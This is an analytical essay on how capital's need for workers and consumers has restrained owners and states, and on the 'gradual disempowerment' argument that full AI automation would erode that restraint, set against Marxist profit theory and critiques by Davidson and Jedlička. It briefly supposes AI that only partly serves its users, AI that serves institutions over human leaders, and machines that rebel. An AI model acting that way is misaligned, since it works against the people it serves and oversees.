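# Capital's Dependence on Human Workers and Consumers, and What Full Automation Would Change

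## What capital needs from people, and how need becomes restraint

In a capitalist economy, most people work for pay, and business owners make their money by hiring them and selling goods, largely to the same people. Owners therefore have some reason not to treat workers and customers too badly, since workers can quit, fall ill or do the job poorly, and customers without money can't buy anything. Political economists have long disputed whether these reasons have ever restrained owners much. AI researchers have recently taken up the question because machines that could do all the work would remove the need for workers, and perhaps for customers as well. In the broadest version of the argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hold that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without human participation. They call this tendency implicit alignment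 and argue that AI may erode it without a sudden takeover.

### Capital, labour share, demand

*Power of Capital* (Reuss 2020) defines a capitalist economy by three features. Private owners hold, and can trade, the land, buildings and machines used in production. People buy and sell the ability to work, mostly through wage jobs. Firms produce for sale, aiming to make a profit. The last two features involve people who need not own any capital, because someone has to sell labour and someone has to buy the product.

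Economics textbooks treat capital as an input to production, alongside labour and land. Karl Marx used the word for a process. In his doctoral thesis, *Mute Compulsion*, the philosopher Søren Mau (2019) sets out Marx's formula for it, M-C-M′, in which money (M) buys commodities (C) that are sold for more money (M′). Merchants did this for thousands of years before capitalism. According to Mau, the change to capitalism began in English farming in the sixteenth century, when people came to depend on this process to survive. Capital, then, is both wealth that its owners invest to get more wealth and the social relation in which they hire others to work with it.

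Suppose a baker spends 600 euros on flour and fuel and 400 on wages, then sells the bread for 1,100, making a profit of 100. If she spends the profit on a holiday, her capital stays the same size, but if she puts it towards a second oven, her capital grows. Turning profit into more capital is called accumulation. The bakery has generated 500 euros of income (1,100 less the 600 paid to suppliers), and 400 of that went to wages, so its labour share is 80%. A country's labour share is the percentage of national income that pays for work, as opposed to income from owning things. Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure of about 60% for the United States.

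Aggregate demand, or total spending on output, consists of household consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP. Those figures do not show whether the other components could grow to replace it.

Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task at lower cost than people. Cost matters because a robot that cooks well but costs more than a cook would not replace the cook. Full automation also requires more than machines outperforming people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which could still leave people with much of the physical work.

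### Mute compulsion

Marx asked why workers who are legally free keep turning up to work for owners. His answer was the "mute compulsion of economic relations", pressure that works without force or persuasion. Mau (2021), in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, develops the phrase into a theory of a third kind of power. Violence acts on people's bodies and ideology acts on their beliefs. Economic power acts on their surroundings, arranging the conditions of survival so that they have little choice about what to do.

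The first of the theory's two steps is that workers depend on capital for their living. Feudal peasants had land and tools, so a lord needed at least the threat of force to get extra work out of them. Wage workers have no such means of feeding themselves, so an employer doesn't need force and can just refuse to hire them. As Marx stressed, they can leave any particular employer but not employers as a class.

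Unemployment makes workers more dependent on capital. When business expands, the demand for labour pushes wages up. Higher wages slow the expansion, so the demand for labour drops and wages fall. The unemployed also make those in work easier to replace, and so easier to discipline. Mau accepts this cyclical argument but not Marx's further claim that the pool of unemployed must grow in the long run, which he thinks rests on questionable assumptions.

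The other step concerns the owners, because competition binds them too. A firm that pays more than its rivals and gets nothing back for it loses business to them. In an interview, Spectre's *On the Economic Power of Capital* (2023), Mau takes the case of a capitalist who wants to pay workers well and protect the environment: such a person can do so only as far as it does not threaten the firm's position in the market. This bears directly on the question of restraint. If competition punishes unprofitable kindness, decent treatment of workers cannot rest for long on the good nature of owners. It has to come from law, from pressure, or from the owners' own need. (The step is weaker for firms with few rivals, which have room to be generous or mean as they like.)

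Some economists would object to the word compulsion. Milton Friedman argued that a household can always produce for itself, so it exchanges only when it benefits. Mau replies that this assumption, which economists usually leave unstated, makes the market look like a sphere of freedom. He is plainly right about a family in a city flat, which cannot live on what it produces itself. Savings, unemployment benefit or a partner's wage do weaken the compulsion, though, and some people have much more of these than others.

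### What owners and governments need

Capital in turn "needs" people, which is shorthand for saying that owners make no profit without workers and buyers. In the Spectre interview, Mau declines to credit capital with agency.

Capital's most obvious need is for labour. Paid labour depends on a good deal of unpaid work, since somebody has to bear and raise the next generation of workers and cook and clean for the present one. Mau, following Marxist feminists, counts this unpaid work among the things capitalist production cannot do without.

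Owners also need skill and cooperation, and hiring someone does not secure either. Erik Olin Wright explains in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000) that a labour contract cannot spell out how hard or how carefully a person must work, and that enforcing it costs money. An employer can spend more on supervision, or can pay above the going rate, known as an efficiency wage, so that workers have more to lose if they are fired. In Germany, employees share in decisions about running the plant through works councils. Drawing on Wolfgang Streeck's research, Wright argues that these councils make new technology and training easier to introduce, because workers who feel secure have less reason to hide what they know. German business has nonetheless resisted any extension of the councils' rights, because they limit managers' freedom to decide alone.

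Capital also needs consumers with purchasing power. Each employer would like to pay its own staff as little as possible but would like other employers to pay generously, because their staff are its customers. If a baker raises wages by 40 euros and her workers spend a twentieth of that on her bread, she gets 2 euros back. Wright calls this a collective action problem. In his view, strong unions help to solve it by stopping single firms from cutting wages while relying on the spending of other firms' workers. Without unions or a government to do this, no single owner may have a reason to pay well, even though all owners need well-paid consumers. Their shared need restrains them only when it becomes a cost to the individual firm.

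Governments have also needed people, as taxpayers and soldiers. In *Forces of Labor*, a history of workers' movements since 1870, Beverly Silver (2003) argues that workers gained leverage over their governments in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when great-power rivalry made them important both in industry and at the front. Workers used that leverage in militant struggles, and governments expanded workers' rights to secure their loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about revenue, that a state funded by its citizens' labour has a reason to look after them that a state funded by AI profits would lack.

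### Withholding and stake

Needing people can restrain firms and states in two ways. The first is people's power to refuse work, purchases, taxes or service. A restaurant owner hesitates to cut her cook's pay if the cook could easily move to a rival restaurant. The second is a stake in people's welfare, where the employer or the state profits when people are healthy, educated or well paid, even if nobody refuses anything. A haulage firm, for example, pays for its drivers' eye tests because crashes are expensive.

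Wright draws a roughly parallel distinction between negative class compromise, in which each side makes concessions because the other can hurt it, and positive class compromise, in which both sides gain from working together. Some cases are hard to classify. Wright treats efficiency wages as a negative compromise because they are a response to workers who quietly resist by slacking, but he notes that the economist George Akerlof saw them more as an exchange of gifts that improves morale.

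Slavery shows that an owner can have a stake in a worker's survival even when the worker can hardly refuse to work, short of flight or revolt. Mau quotes Marx's remark that the slave works out of fear, though his existence "is guaranteed", whereas the free worker has to secure his own by repeatedly selling his labour. An owner who has paid for a slave loses money if the slave dies, and so has reason to keep him alive and fit. That gives the owner a reason to provide food and perhaps a doctor when doing so is profitable, but not to spare the whip when whipping is more profitable. A casual dock labourer in a boom is in the opposite position. The men hiring him must meet his price to get the day's work done, but they may never see him again and have no stake in his future health.

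An employer's stake in a worker also shrinks as replacements get cheaper. An employer with many applicants waiting loses little when one worker falls ill. Owners as a group still need enough healthy workers, but, as in the bread-buying problem, a single employer may have no stake in keeping them healthy.

### Where the power to refuse comes from

Wright distinguishes associational power, which workers gain by organising in unions, parties or works councils, from structural power, which comes from their position in the economy whether or not they organise. Silver divides structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when employers would struggle to replace them because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a time without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when stopping their own work stops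 many other jobs.

If a crane operator in a container port stops work, the ship stays at the quay, lorries queue at the gate, and an inland factory that keeps no stock of parts may soon have to halt its line. A handful of operators would have this workplace power even if many other people could learn the job. Silver names docks, railways and airports as places where small groups can disrupt an entire economy, above all in poorer countries that depend on a few exports. A woman who cleans the port's offices has almost no workplace power, because if she stops, the bins fill up but the port keeps running. Her marketplace power falls as unemployment rises. When jobs are plentiful the port may struggle to replace her, but in a slump it can do so within days. Her best hope is associational power, ideally in a union that includes the crane operators.

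Whether a stake counts for much may also depend on how well workers are organised. Wright proposes that owners' interests follow a reversed J as workers' organisation grows stronger. Owners do best when workers are disorganised, worst when unions can disrupt production but are too weak to enforce a bargain, and somewhat better again when unions can enforce wage restraint and cooperation. He cites Calmfors and Driffill's comparison of 18 OECD countries over 1963–85, in which economies performed best with either very centralised or very decentralised wage bargaining. That study measured national performance, not owners' interests, and Wright concedes that direct evidence for his curve's shape is hard to find. If he is right, owners who gain from cooperation would still prefer compliant workers, and only the threat of opposition would keep those owners to the deal, so the stake would depend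 on workers' power to withhold their labour.

New technology can push these kinds of power in opposite directions. The assembly line made craft skills obsolete, which cut marketplace power, and early observers were certain it would end labour movements. But it also let a few well-placed workers halt a whole plant, and mass unions followed. Silver uses this episode to question later claims that the labour movement is dead. The warning is fair, but the assembly line still needed workers. Under full automation, neither the crane operator nor the cleaner would have structural power as a worker, and their union would have to manage without an effective strike.

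How much people would lose depends on whether employers and governments treated them better where they needed them more, or sometimes coerced them harder. Where treatment did improve, it also matters whether this was because people could refuse to work or because employers and governments gained from their welfare. The record will not always show which, since a successful threat to strike may never lead to one. If full automation removes both reasons, would anything else, such as the vote or the law, restrain owners and governments once they no longer need the people it protects?

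## The gradual-disempowerment argument and its critics

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote and the law would keep protecting people whom owners and governments no longer need. They argue that voting and consumer choice get much of their power from owners' and governments' dependence on people, which AI would end. In their scenario, people would lose influence without a machine revolt or a plot by owners. Firms, ministries and media companies would each replace people with AI because it was cheaper or worked better, and together those decisions would leave people with little say.

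### The six claims

The argument runs as follows.

1. Economies, states and cultures are at present "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they mostly reward and produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems' reliance on human labour and thinking also keeps them aligned, implicitly.
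3. If AI reduces that reliance, explicit and implicit alignment both weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest.
6. Drift in all of them together would probably leave people unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

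The claim that explicit alignment would weaken along with implicit alignment is stronger for strikes and boycotts than for voting. Strikes depend on structural power, and boycotts work only if the participants have money to spend. But an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. For voting to weaken, governments would have to find ways to ignore or manage voters, so the argument needs a separate account of how states would behave.

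As Kulveit and colleagues use the term, implicit alignment covers both people's power to withhold their cooperation and institutions' stake in people's welfare. The distinction does not matter under full automation, because both would disappear, but in a half-automated economy one could remain without the other. For example, a hospital that still needed ten surgeons might pamper them because they could leave, but lose interest in the health of the porters it had replaced.

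### How the economy would stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate an aligned economy. Many people want coffee and can pay for it, so firms can profit from growing the beans, roasting them and running cafés. None of these firms has to care about the drinker, but she needs money to buy the coffee, and most people get most of their money from wages. If she loses her job to a machine and has no other income, she wants coffee as much as before, but businesses no longer have a financial reason to make it for her.

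The paper gives four incentives for firms to replace people with AI. The most familiar is competitive pressure. A company that requires human managers to approve each investment or delivery route will be slower and more expensive than a rival that leaves those decisions to AI, and it will lose business. The competition that Mau describes as binding owners here also threatens the managers' own jobs.

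Scalability is the next incentive. Training a new radiologist takes more than a decade, but a firm with one working AI system can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power.

Gaps in governance also encourage employers to replace people with AI. An employer of people must pay at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, while AI comes with few equivalent costs. Suppose a clerk costs an employer 3,000 euros a month in pay and another 600 in contributions, and software that does the same work costs 3,200. The employer saves 400 euros a month by switching, but only because of the contributions. Without them, the clerk would be 200 euros cheaper than the software.

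The last incentive is anticipatory disinvestment. If firms expect to automate a job, they stop training people for it, and students who expect the same choose another subject. A few years later, good human candidates are scarce, which makes automation even more attractive. This could happen even if the forecasts overestimated the machines.

None of this would be alarming if people moved into other work, as the children of hand-loom weavers did, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI, unlike earlier machines, could do the new jobs too. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how complete automation becomes. If machines remain unable to do some kinds of work, or customers insist on having a person do them, the people who do that work keep some of their leverage.

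How people fare after losing their economic role depends on whether the loss is relative or absolute. Suppose a retired nurse receives 1,500 euros a month from a pension fund, and her income doubles while the economy, run mostly by machines, grows tenfold. Her share of total income falls to a fifth of its former size, but if prices hold steady she can buy twice as much. This is relative disempowerment, because she has less influence over what the economy makes even though she is better off.

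Land is harder to multiply than machines. If automated businesses bid up rents in step with the whole economy, the nurse's flat now costs 5,000 euros and she has 3,000. Competition for land, energy and materials could in this way make relative disempowerment absolute, leaving people unable to pay for food or shelter in an economy richer than any before it. Whether rents would rise that far depends on how much land and energy the machines use and how much of each the law reserves for people. A government that still answered to people like her could presumably reserve enough.

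The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had already made the bargaining-power part of this case in "The Turing Trap" (2022). He argued that as machines become better substitutes for human labour, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If machines instead extend what workers can do, workers keep the power to insist on a share of the proceeds. Brynjolfsson thought that technologists, managers and policymakers had too strong an incentive to automate, which suggests that better incentives could steer AI towards helping workers. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic because they expect firms that hold back from automating to lose to their competitors. They also extend the argument from workers' pay to states and culture.

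### States, culture and the loss of correctives

A government needs soldiers, police and officials as well as revenue, and any of these people may resist orders. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and a clerk can apply a cruel rule slowly or leniently. Automated policing and administration would remove this risk for rulers, just as AI profits, like oil money, would free them from relying on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep signing laws but to rely on AI systems to suggest, draft and carry them out.

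*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same reasoning to culture. A creed that told its followers to stop working or eating would have died out along with them, so cultures have had to keep people alive and productive. Once machines do the work, a society could grow richer while ideas that harm its members spread.

When one of these systems fails people, they usually turn to another, as when voters elect a government to restrain employers. Suppose displaced office workers campaign for a tax on automated firms. The firms can spend their profits on lobbying and on media that present automation as progress, and the government already depends on them for most of its revenue. The workers cannot strike because the firms no longer employ them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect drift in the economy to disable the political and cultural means of correcting it, and they think the loss of human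 influence could become irreversible.

The example assumes that influence runs mainly outward from the firms. It would run the other way if a government taxed the firms early, while it still drew most of its revenue from wages, so interdependence alone does not determine the direction. The paper's argument also depends on the pressure to replace people being stronger than the institutions that would resist it. The paper supports this mostly by describing the incentives, without measuring them against the resistance.

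### "Fairly aligned" or a system of domination

Marxists also hold that capital's need for workers limits what owners can do, but they would object to calling the result alignment. For example, a mining company might pipe clean water to its town because sick miners dig less coal. Kulveit and colleagues could count this as implicit alignment, since people want the water and the company's reliance on them gives it a reason to supply it. A Marxist would say that the company is keeping its workers fit to work, and would ask why the miners have to live on its terms at all. On either account, the company would lose its reason to maintain the water supply if machines replaced the miners.

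In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues disclaim any judgment about whether existing systems are just. This narrows their disagreement with Marxists a good deal, because "fairly aligned" then means only that the systems deliver much of what people want, which a Marxist could accept in the case of water. The remaining disagreement is partly over remedies. People who think the old arrangement worked tolerably well will want to keep workers in their jobs and involved in decisions, while those who saw it as domination have little reason to send miners back underground and will ask who should own the machines.

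Marxists might also disagree with the paper about who wins, since Marx is naturally read as predicting that owners gain whatever workers lose. Mau's version is closer to the view of Kulveit and colleagues because in it competition rules the owners too. The same competition that keeps an owner from being generous to his workers may also force him to give up control of important decisions.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, dispute the argument's starting point. They come from post-growth economics, a school that rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. In their view, the present economy is already misaligned with human wellbeing and the environment, so AI systems developed within it are unlikely to be aligned with either. They point out that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which mark the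 limits of a safe environment, while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs.

If that is right, it weakens the claim that economies are fairly aligned with people, and it also bears on how much the need for workers ever protected them. Billions go short in an economy that runs on human labour, and many of them do work that others depend on without earning enough to live on. The environmental evidence is less relevant to this second point, because nobody would expect the need for workers to protect a river, which has no labour to withhold.

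The rest of the argument still stands after this correction. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that AI may pursue existing bad incentives more effectively, and O'Neill and colleagues in effect make that claim their whole case. O'Neill and colleagues write that building very capable AI in a growth-driven economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth, but training a system to write software does not give it the goal of raising GDP. More plausibly, the firms that own such systems would use them to grow, whatever the systems were trained on. O'Neill and colleagues would change the economy's aim, with caps on resource use and AI held as a commons, and would not be satisfied with keeping people in their present jobs.

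### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their power but doubts that everyone would. He argues that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, developers could keep making more of them until their wages fell to the cost of running them. If that didn't happen, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. Humanity would keep the money, though a small fraction of people would hold nearly all of it.

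Davidson's case about governments has the same shape. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the two or three governments that matter most. Provided that engineers have learned to build AI that does what its developers intend, these people could ask a truthful adviser where things were heading. Why, he asks, would they compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, when so few of them would have to agree? He guesses that an outcome in which every human loses power, despite well-behaved AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI. (He calls his notes "very rough".)

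The objection applies mainly to the paper's last claim, that people in general end up powerless. It does little to weaken the claim that the need for people has acted as a restraint. Davidson agrees that states lose an incentive to put citizens first once citizens' labour is worth nothing, and he counts this as one way power could become concentrated.

Jan Kulveit answered in a comment beneath the essay that share ownership and taxes on AI both depend on a state willing to enforce them, so more would depend on the state than does now. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant argued that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange, and it does not depend on AI misbehaving. Wages are a kind of insurance against being robbed, including by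 one's own government, and people living wholly on dividends or benefits would not have it.

Kulveit also doubted that people with formal power would keep real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how they spend the money. He suggested that governments' AI systems would likewise serve the institution, and the people at its head would rubber-stamp the results. If the systems served particular leaders instead, a republic would become a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why leaders at risk of becoming figureheads would not see it coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter objected to the royal example because English and French kings did not just gradually become ceremonial. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave up power knowing this.

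Davidson then tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, where firms can make big profits by deploying AI that only partly serves its users. The blocs can't reach a deal, because none can trust another's AI without inspecting the data and code behind it, and none will open its own to inspection. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

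It may not matter much to the retired nurse which of them is right. Whether power belongs to a few dozen executives or to institutions that nobody really runs, it no longer depends on her. But the executives would at least be human, so someone might shame, persuade or overthrow them.

### Conflict and resistance

Davidson also thinks that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) centres its critique on how people respond. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction against it. He thinks the scenarios borrow a view of society as interlocking systems, a view that tends to leave out conflict and people's capacity to organise. As a result, he says, the scenarios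 treat people as onlookers.

Jedlička's historical cases include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers harmed by machinery. He can imagine societies splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance of people it has displaced.

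Jedlička calls the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives, the "social singularity". A prediction of disempowerment might then turn out to be wrong because people believed it and acted to prevent it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger traditions of protecting workers than the United States, and the Communist Party tightly controls the Chinese economy, so he finds a uniform slide into "global and permanent" disempowerment implausible.

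The complaint about one-way feedback challenges the claim that drift in one system spreads to the others, and I think it is half right. Voting, strikes and boycotts are negative feedback, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss as explicit alignment and argue that AI would weaken. So they do not ignore correction, but they say little about the struggle over whether these correctives survive. The argument from divergence challenges the last claim, about humanity as a whole. It has less force if countries compete, since a state that accepted lower output to protect its workers could fall behind one that did not.

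The historical cases support Jedlička's argument less than he needs. He concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the Luddites did not stop the power loom. These cases show that people resist, but they leave open whether resistance changes the outcome. The screenwriters are a better example of successful pressure, but they had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. A studio whose software wrote scripts that audiences liked just as well could wait out a strike indefinitely.

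*Gradual Disempowerment* offers a possible reply, which is that people lose the means to resist as they become less needed. AI would weaken strikes and let security forces watch and contain protests without relying on soldiers' obedience. Jedlička notices this assumption about security forces and takes it as a sign that the paper passes over open conflict too quickly. He does not show that a revolt against automated police would succeed. He accepts that a suppressed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

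Much then depends on the order in which people lose their jobs. If desk work is automated first, millions of angry, well-educated people will be looking for allies while power stations, ports and police forces still need human staff. The office workers would have little leverage, but a crane operator or police officer who sided with them would have plenty. If police and port work is automated first, office workers could still have their jobs, and feel no need to protest, when their potential allies lose that leverage.

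## Marxist theory on what capital loses when it stops employing people

One strand of Marxism holds that profit comes only from people's work, so owners who automated everything would eliminate their own profits. This contradicts Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that firms can keep replacing people with machines, and profit by it, until hardly any workers are left. If the Marxist view is right, gradual disempowerment would run into an economic crisis before it was complete, and capital would always need workers.

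Marx also made the more modest claim that the people who work for capital can obstruct it. This claim is easy to confuse with his theory of where profit comes from, because both make living labour (Marx's term for people at work, as opposed to the past work stored in machines) matter to owners. But workers might be able to stop production even if profit had nothing to do with labour.

### Profit as unpaid work

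Marx tried to explain how employers as a group can get rich even if everyone trades at a fair price. *Humans, Robots and Values* (Renaud and Cockshott, 2016) explains his answer by distinguishing power, which is the ability to do work, from the work itself. Renaud and Cockshott trace this distinction to James Watt's steam engines. A worker sells her ability to work for a day at a price that covers her living costs. How much work the employer gets for that price depends on the length and pace of the day.

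If a spinner works eight hours and in four of them adds as much value to the cotton as her wage is worth, she works the other four for nothing. Marx called the value she adds in those unpaid hours surplus value (s). He called wages variable capital (v) because the owner gets back more value than he spends on them. Spending on machines and materials is constant capital (c) because it passes on only its own value to the product. A £1,000 loom that lasts ten years, for example, passes on £100 of its value to the cloth each year. The rate of exploitation is s/v, here 100%, but the owner cares about the return on everything he has spent, which is the profit rate, s/(c+v).

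Keep exploitation at 100%, move £100 of capital from wages into machines a bit at a time, and the profit rate drops:

| Constant capital (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Profit rate, s/(c+v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £50 | £50 | 50% |
| £90 | £10 | £10 | 10% |
| £99 | £1 | £1 | 1% |
| £100 | £0 | £0 | 0% |

The owner could make up only a little of the difference by exploiting his remaining workers harder. In the £99 row, £1 of wages buys work that adds £2 of value. Even if he paid those workers nothing, he would keep the full £2 and earn only about 2%.

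Marx gave a similar series of figures in *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published from Marx's manuscripts in 1894. The rate of profit starts at 66⅔%, when constant capital is half of wages, and falls to 20%, when constant capital is four times wages. Marx called the fall a tendency because other forces could slow it. He also expected total profit to grow while the rate fell. In one example, the working population rises from two million to three million and total profit rises by half, but the profit rate halves because constant capital nearly quadruples.

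So Marx's law describes an economy that keeps hiring. Kosar (2024) argues in *Marx, Automation and the Future of Work* that Marx did not consider capitalism without workers in any detail, since he was living through one of the greatest expansions of wage labour in history. The main exception is a passage in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, where he imagines workers stepping aside from a production process that runs mostly on science and machinery, and production for exchange breaking down as a result. The journalist Paul Mason reads this as a forecast of information technology dissolving capitalism, which he thinks is already happening. Kosar reads it as a thought experiment about the conditions for a collapse that would not happen by itself.

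Marxists disagree about Marx's law of the falling rate of profit even when it is applied to ordinary capitalism. Chris Harman, who considered the law central to Marx's account of crises, complained in 1984 that other Marxists often denied that it was. *Chapter 13*, an online reading guide to *Capital*, notes that the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich rejects the law altogether and that others have defended it against him.

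### The argument applied to AI

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, turns the profit claim into a model of the transition. AI systems become more capable and cheaper over time. Their capability sets a ceiling on the share of work that firms could hand over to them, and the share that firms actually hand over creeps up towards this ceiling, faster once AI costs less than a wage. Song assumes that only the remaining human work creates new value. The profit rate is then

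r = e·w·(1 − α)·L / [c₀ + m·α·L + w·(1 − α)·L]

where α is the share of work that AI has taken over, L the total amount of work, w the wage, m the cost of having AI do one unit of work, e the rate of exploitation and c₀ the older machinery and buildings. As α approaches 1 the numerator goes to zero. The denominator does not, because the machinery is still there. Song illustrates this with invented settings. The profit rate is 86% when AI does none of the work, 44% when it does about 65%, and 4.6% when it does 99%. There is also a lag: AI becomes able to do 99% of the work about nine periods before firms have it do that much.

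Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, opens with the argument that a Marxist would seem "at first" to make. On this reasoning, near-total automation leaves a tiny wage bill and therefore tiny surplus value, however hard the firm exploits its workers, and capitalists will not invest for a return of zero. But a tiny wage bill does not guarantee tiny surplus value, since a wage bill of £1 could yield a surplus of £20 if the rate of exploitation reached 2,000%. In Marx's theory, the number of hours people work limits surplus value, and that number does approach zero.

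The weak point in Song's model is how it values older machinery. By the time AI does 99% of the work, wages come to about 1.6 units and AI to about 1, while the old machinery and buildings still count for their original 40. Nearly all the capital in the calculation is therefore plant that people built before the transition. But Marx valued a loom by the labour needed to make another one now, not by the labour originally spent on it, and that labour almost disappears if machines do 99% of the work of making looms. If the old plant is valued at 0.4 instead of 40, Song's formula gives a profit rate of about 64%, which is lower than 86% but far from a collapse. With full automation in every industry, including those that build the machines, no labour goes into anything, and the profit rate is undefined (zero divided by zero).

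### Machines that make machines

The opposing case is easiest to see in an economy with no people. Suppose 100 machines run for a year, building 120 new ones before they wear out. The owner replaces the original 100 and has 20 left over, a surplus of 20%, though nobody has worked. Next year he can run all 120 and get 144.

A defender of Marx would answer that a surplus of 20 machines is not a surplus of value, and that competition would push the price of machines down until the profit was gone. But the firm's costs are also machines. If the price halves, the 20 left over and the 100 that wore out both lose half their worth, so the return is still 20%. The owner probably wouldn't mind that the spare machines have no value under the labour theory of value.

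Renaud and Cockshott make this argument with a model by John von Neumann, the mathematician who also helped to design the modern computer. In it an economy grows by turning out the same goods that it uses up, in the same proportions. Von Neumann proved that one growth rate and one set of prices go together, with every industry earning a profit rate equal to the rate of growth. Labour has no special place. It is a produced input like any other, which the economy makes out of food, clothing and so on. As Renaud and Cockshott point out, the mathematics doesn't change if robots supply the labour. The result is an economy of competing firms, staffed by robots, that put all their output into more robots until they reach the physical limits of the Earth. With a small adjustment the economy stops growing and spends its whole surplus on luxuries for the owners. (Whether firms could sell their output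 without wage earners is a separate question.)

Renaud and Cockshott defend the labour theory of value, but they concede that firms could make a profit without workers once "universal" robots could do any job. To support the theory, they cite studies in which the labour needed for each industry's output has a correlation of more than 95% with what that output sells for. (Large industries employ more people and also sell more, so some of that correlation would appear whatever determined prices.) They accept that growing use of robots lowers the profit rate for now, and cite Japan, where robots were common and returns on capital had fallen very low. That forecast holds only while every industry still needs some human labour.

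Renaud and Cockshott also argue more directly against labour's special role. If oil were treated as the source of value and everything were priced by the barrels that go into it, oil would yield a surplus just as labour does, because producing a barrel of oil takes less than a barrel. The same is true of steel or electricity. On this reasoning, a surplus comes from the whole system producing more than it uses up. Renaud and Cockshott still prefer labour because it predicts prices better than oil or steel does. They suspect this is because people are the only resource that can do almost any job, which would no longer be true if there were universal robots.

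In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio challenged the claim that the profit rate tends to fall, for economies that still have workers. He proved that if firms adopt only techniques that cut their costs at current prices, and real wages (the goods that an hour's pay buys) stay the same, the economy-wide profit rate cannot fall. Suppose a farm uses 50 tonnes of grain as seed, pays 30 workers a tonne each and harvests 100 tonnes. Its costs are 80 tonnes and its profit is 20, a rate of 25%. A new method produces the same harvest with 60 tonnes of grain, used as seed and as fuel for machinery, and 12 workers at the same wage. Ignoring the cost of the machinery itself, total costs fall to 72 tonnes and the profit rate rises to 39%, even though the ratio of spending on seed and fuel to spending on wages rises from about 1.7 to 5.

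Marx's table shows a different result because it holds the rate of exploitation at 100%. On the farm, the rate rises from 67% to 233%, since each worker now adds 3⅓ tonnes to the harvest and is still paid one. If the farm can then run on 70 tonnes of seed and fuel with no workers, its profit rate is 43%.

The theorem allows the profit rate to fall if wages rise along with productivity, though workers whom machines can replace are poorly placed to demand higher wages. Andrew Kliman and other defenders of Marx object that Okishio values inputs and outputs at the same prices. A farmer who buys seed when grain is expensive and sells the harvest after a new method has made grain cheap can earn a lower return. That loss is real, but it lasts only as long as prices keep falling, and it does not depend on whether anyone works on the farm.

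### Could machines count as workers?

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist book about AI, Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff question a different part of the profit claim, Marx's view that labour must be human. In Marx's account, people plan what they make before they make it, whereas machines hold only "dead labour", which a living worker has to set in motion. In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview with Justie about the book, Dyer-Witheford said Marx could think this way because the machines of his day still needed crowds of workers. AI research raises the possibility that the distinction between living and dead labour will collapse. According to Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020), the three writers draw on animal studies and on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to argue that creativity and cognition are not exclusive to people.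 A machine with general intelligence might then create surplus value, and humanity could become, in the book's words, "outdated hardware".

A Marxist could reply that a machine, however clever, is not a wage worker. For Marx, a wage worker owns her ability to work and has to sell it to live, whereas a firm owns its machines outright. This works as a definition, but it makes the source of profit depend on the legal status of whatever does the work. Two factories could have identical output and costs, one staffed by people and the other by machines that can do everything those people do. It would be strange if only the first could make a profit.

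If Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors are right, the labour theory of value can hold and owners can still do without people. Renaud and Cockshott add that machines able to do everything people do might also have people's motives and rebel, as the androids do in Philip K. Dick's fiction. Owners would then face resistance from their workforce again, but not on behalf of human beings.

### Machinery against strikes

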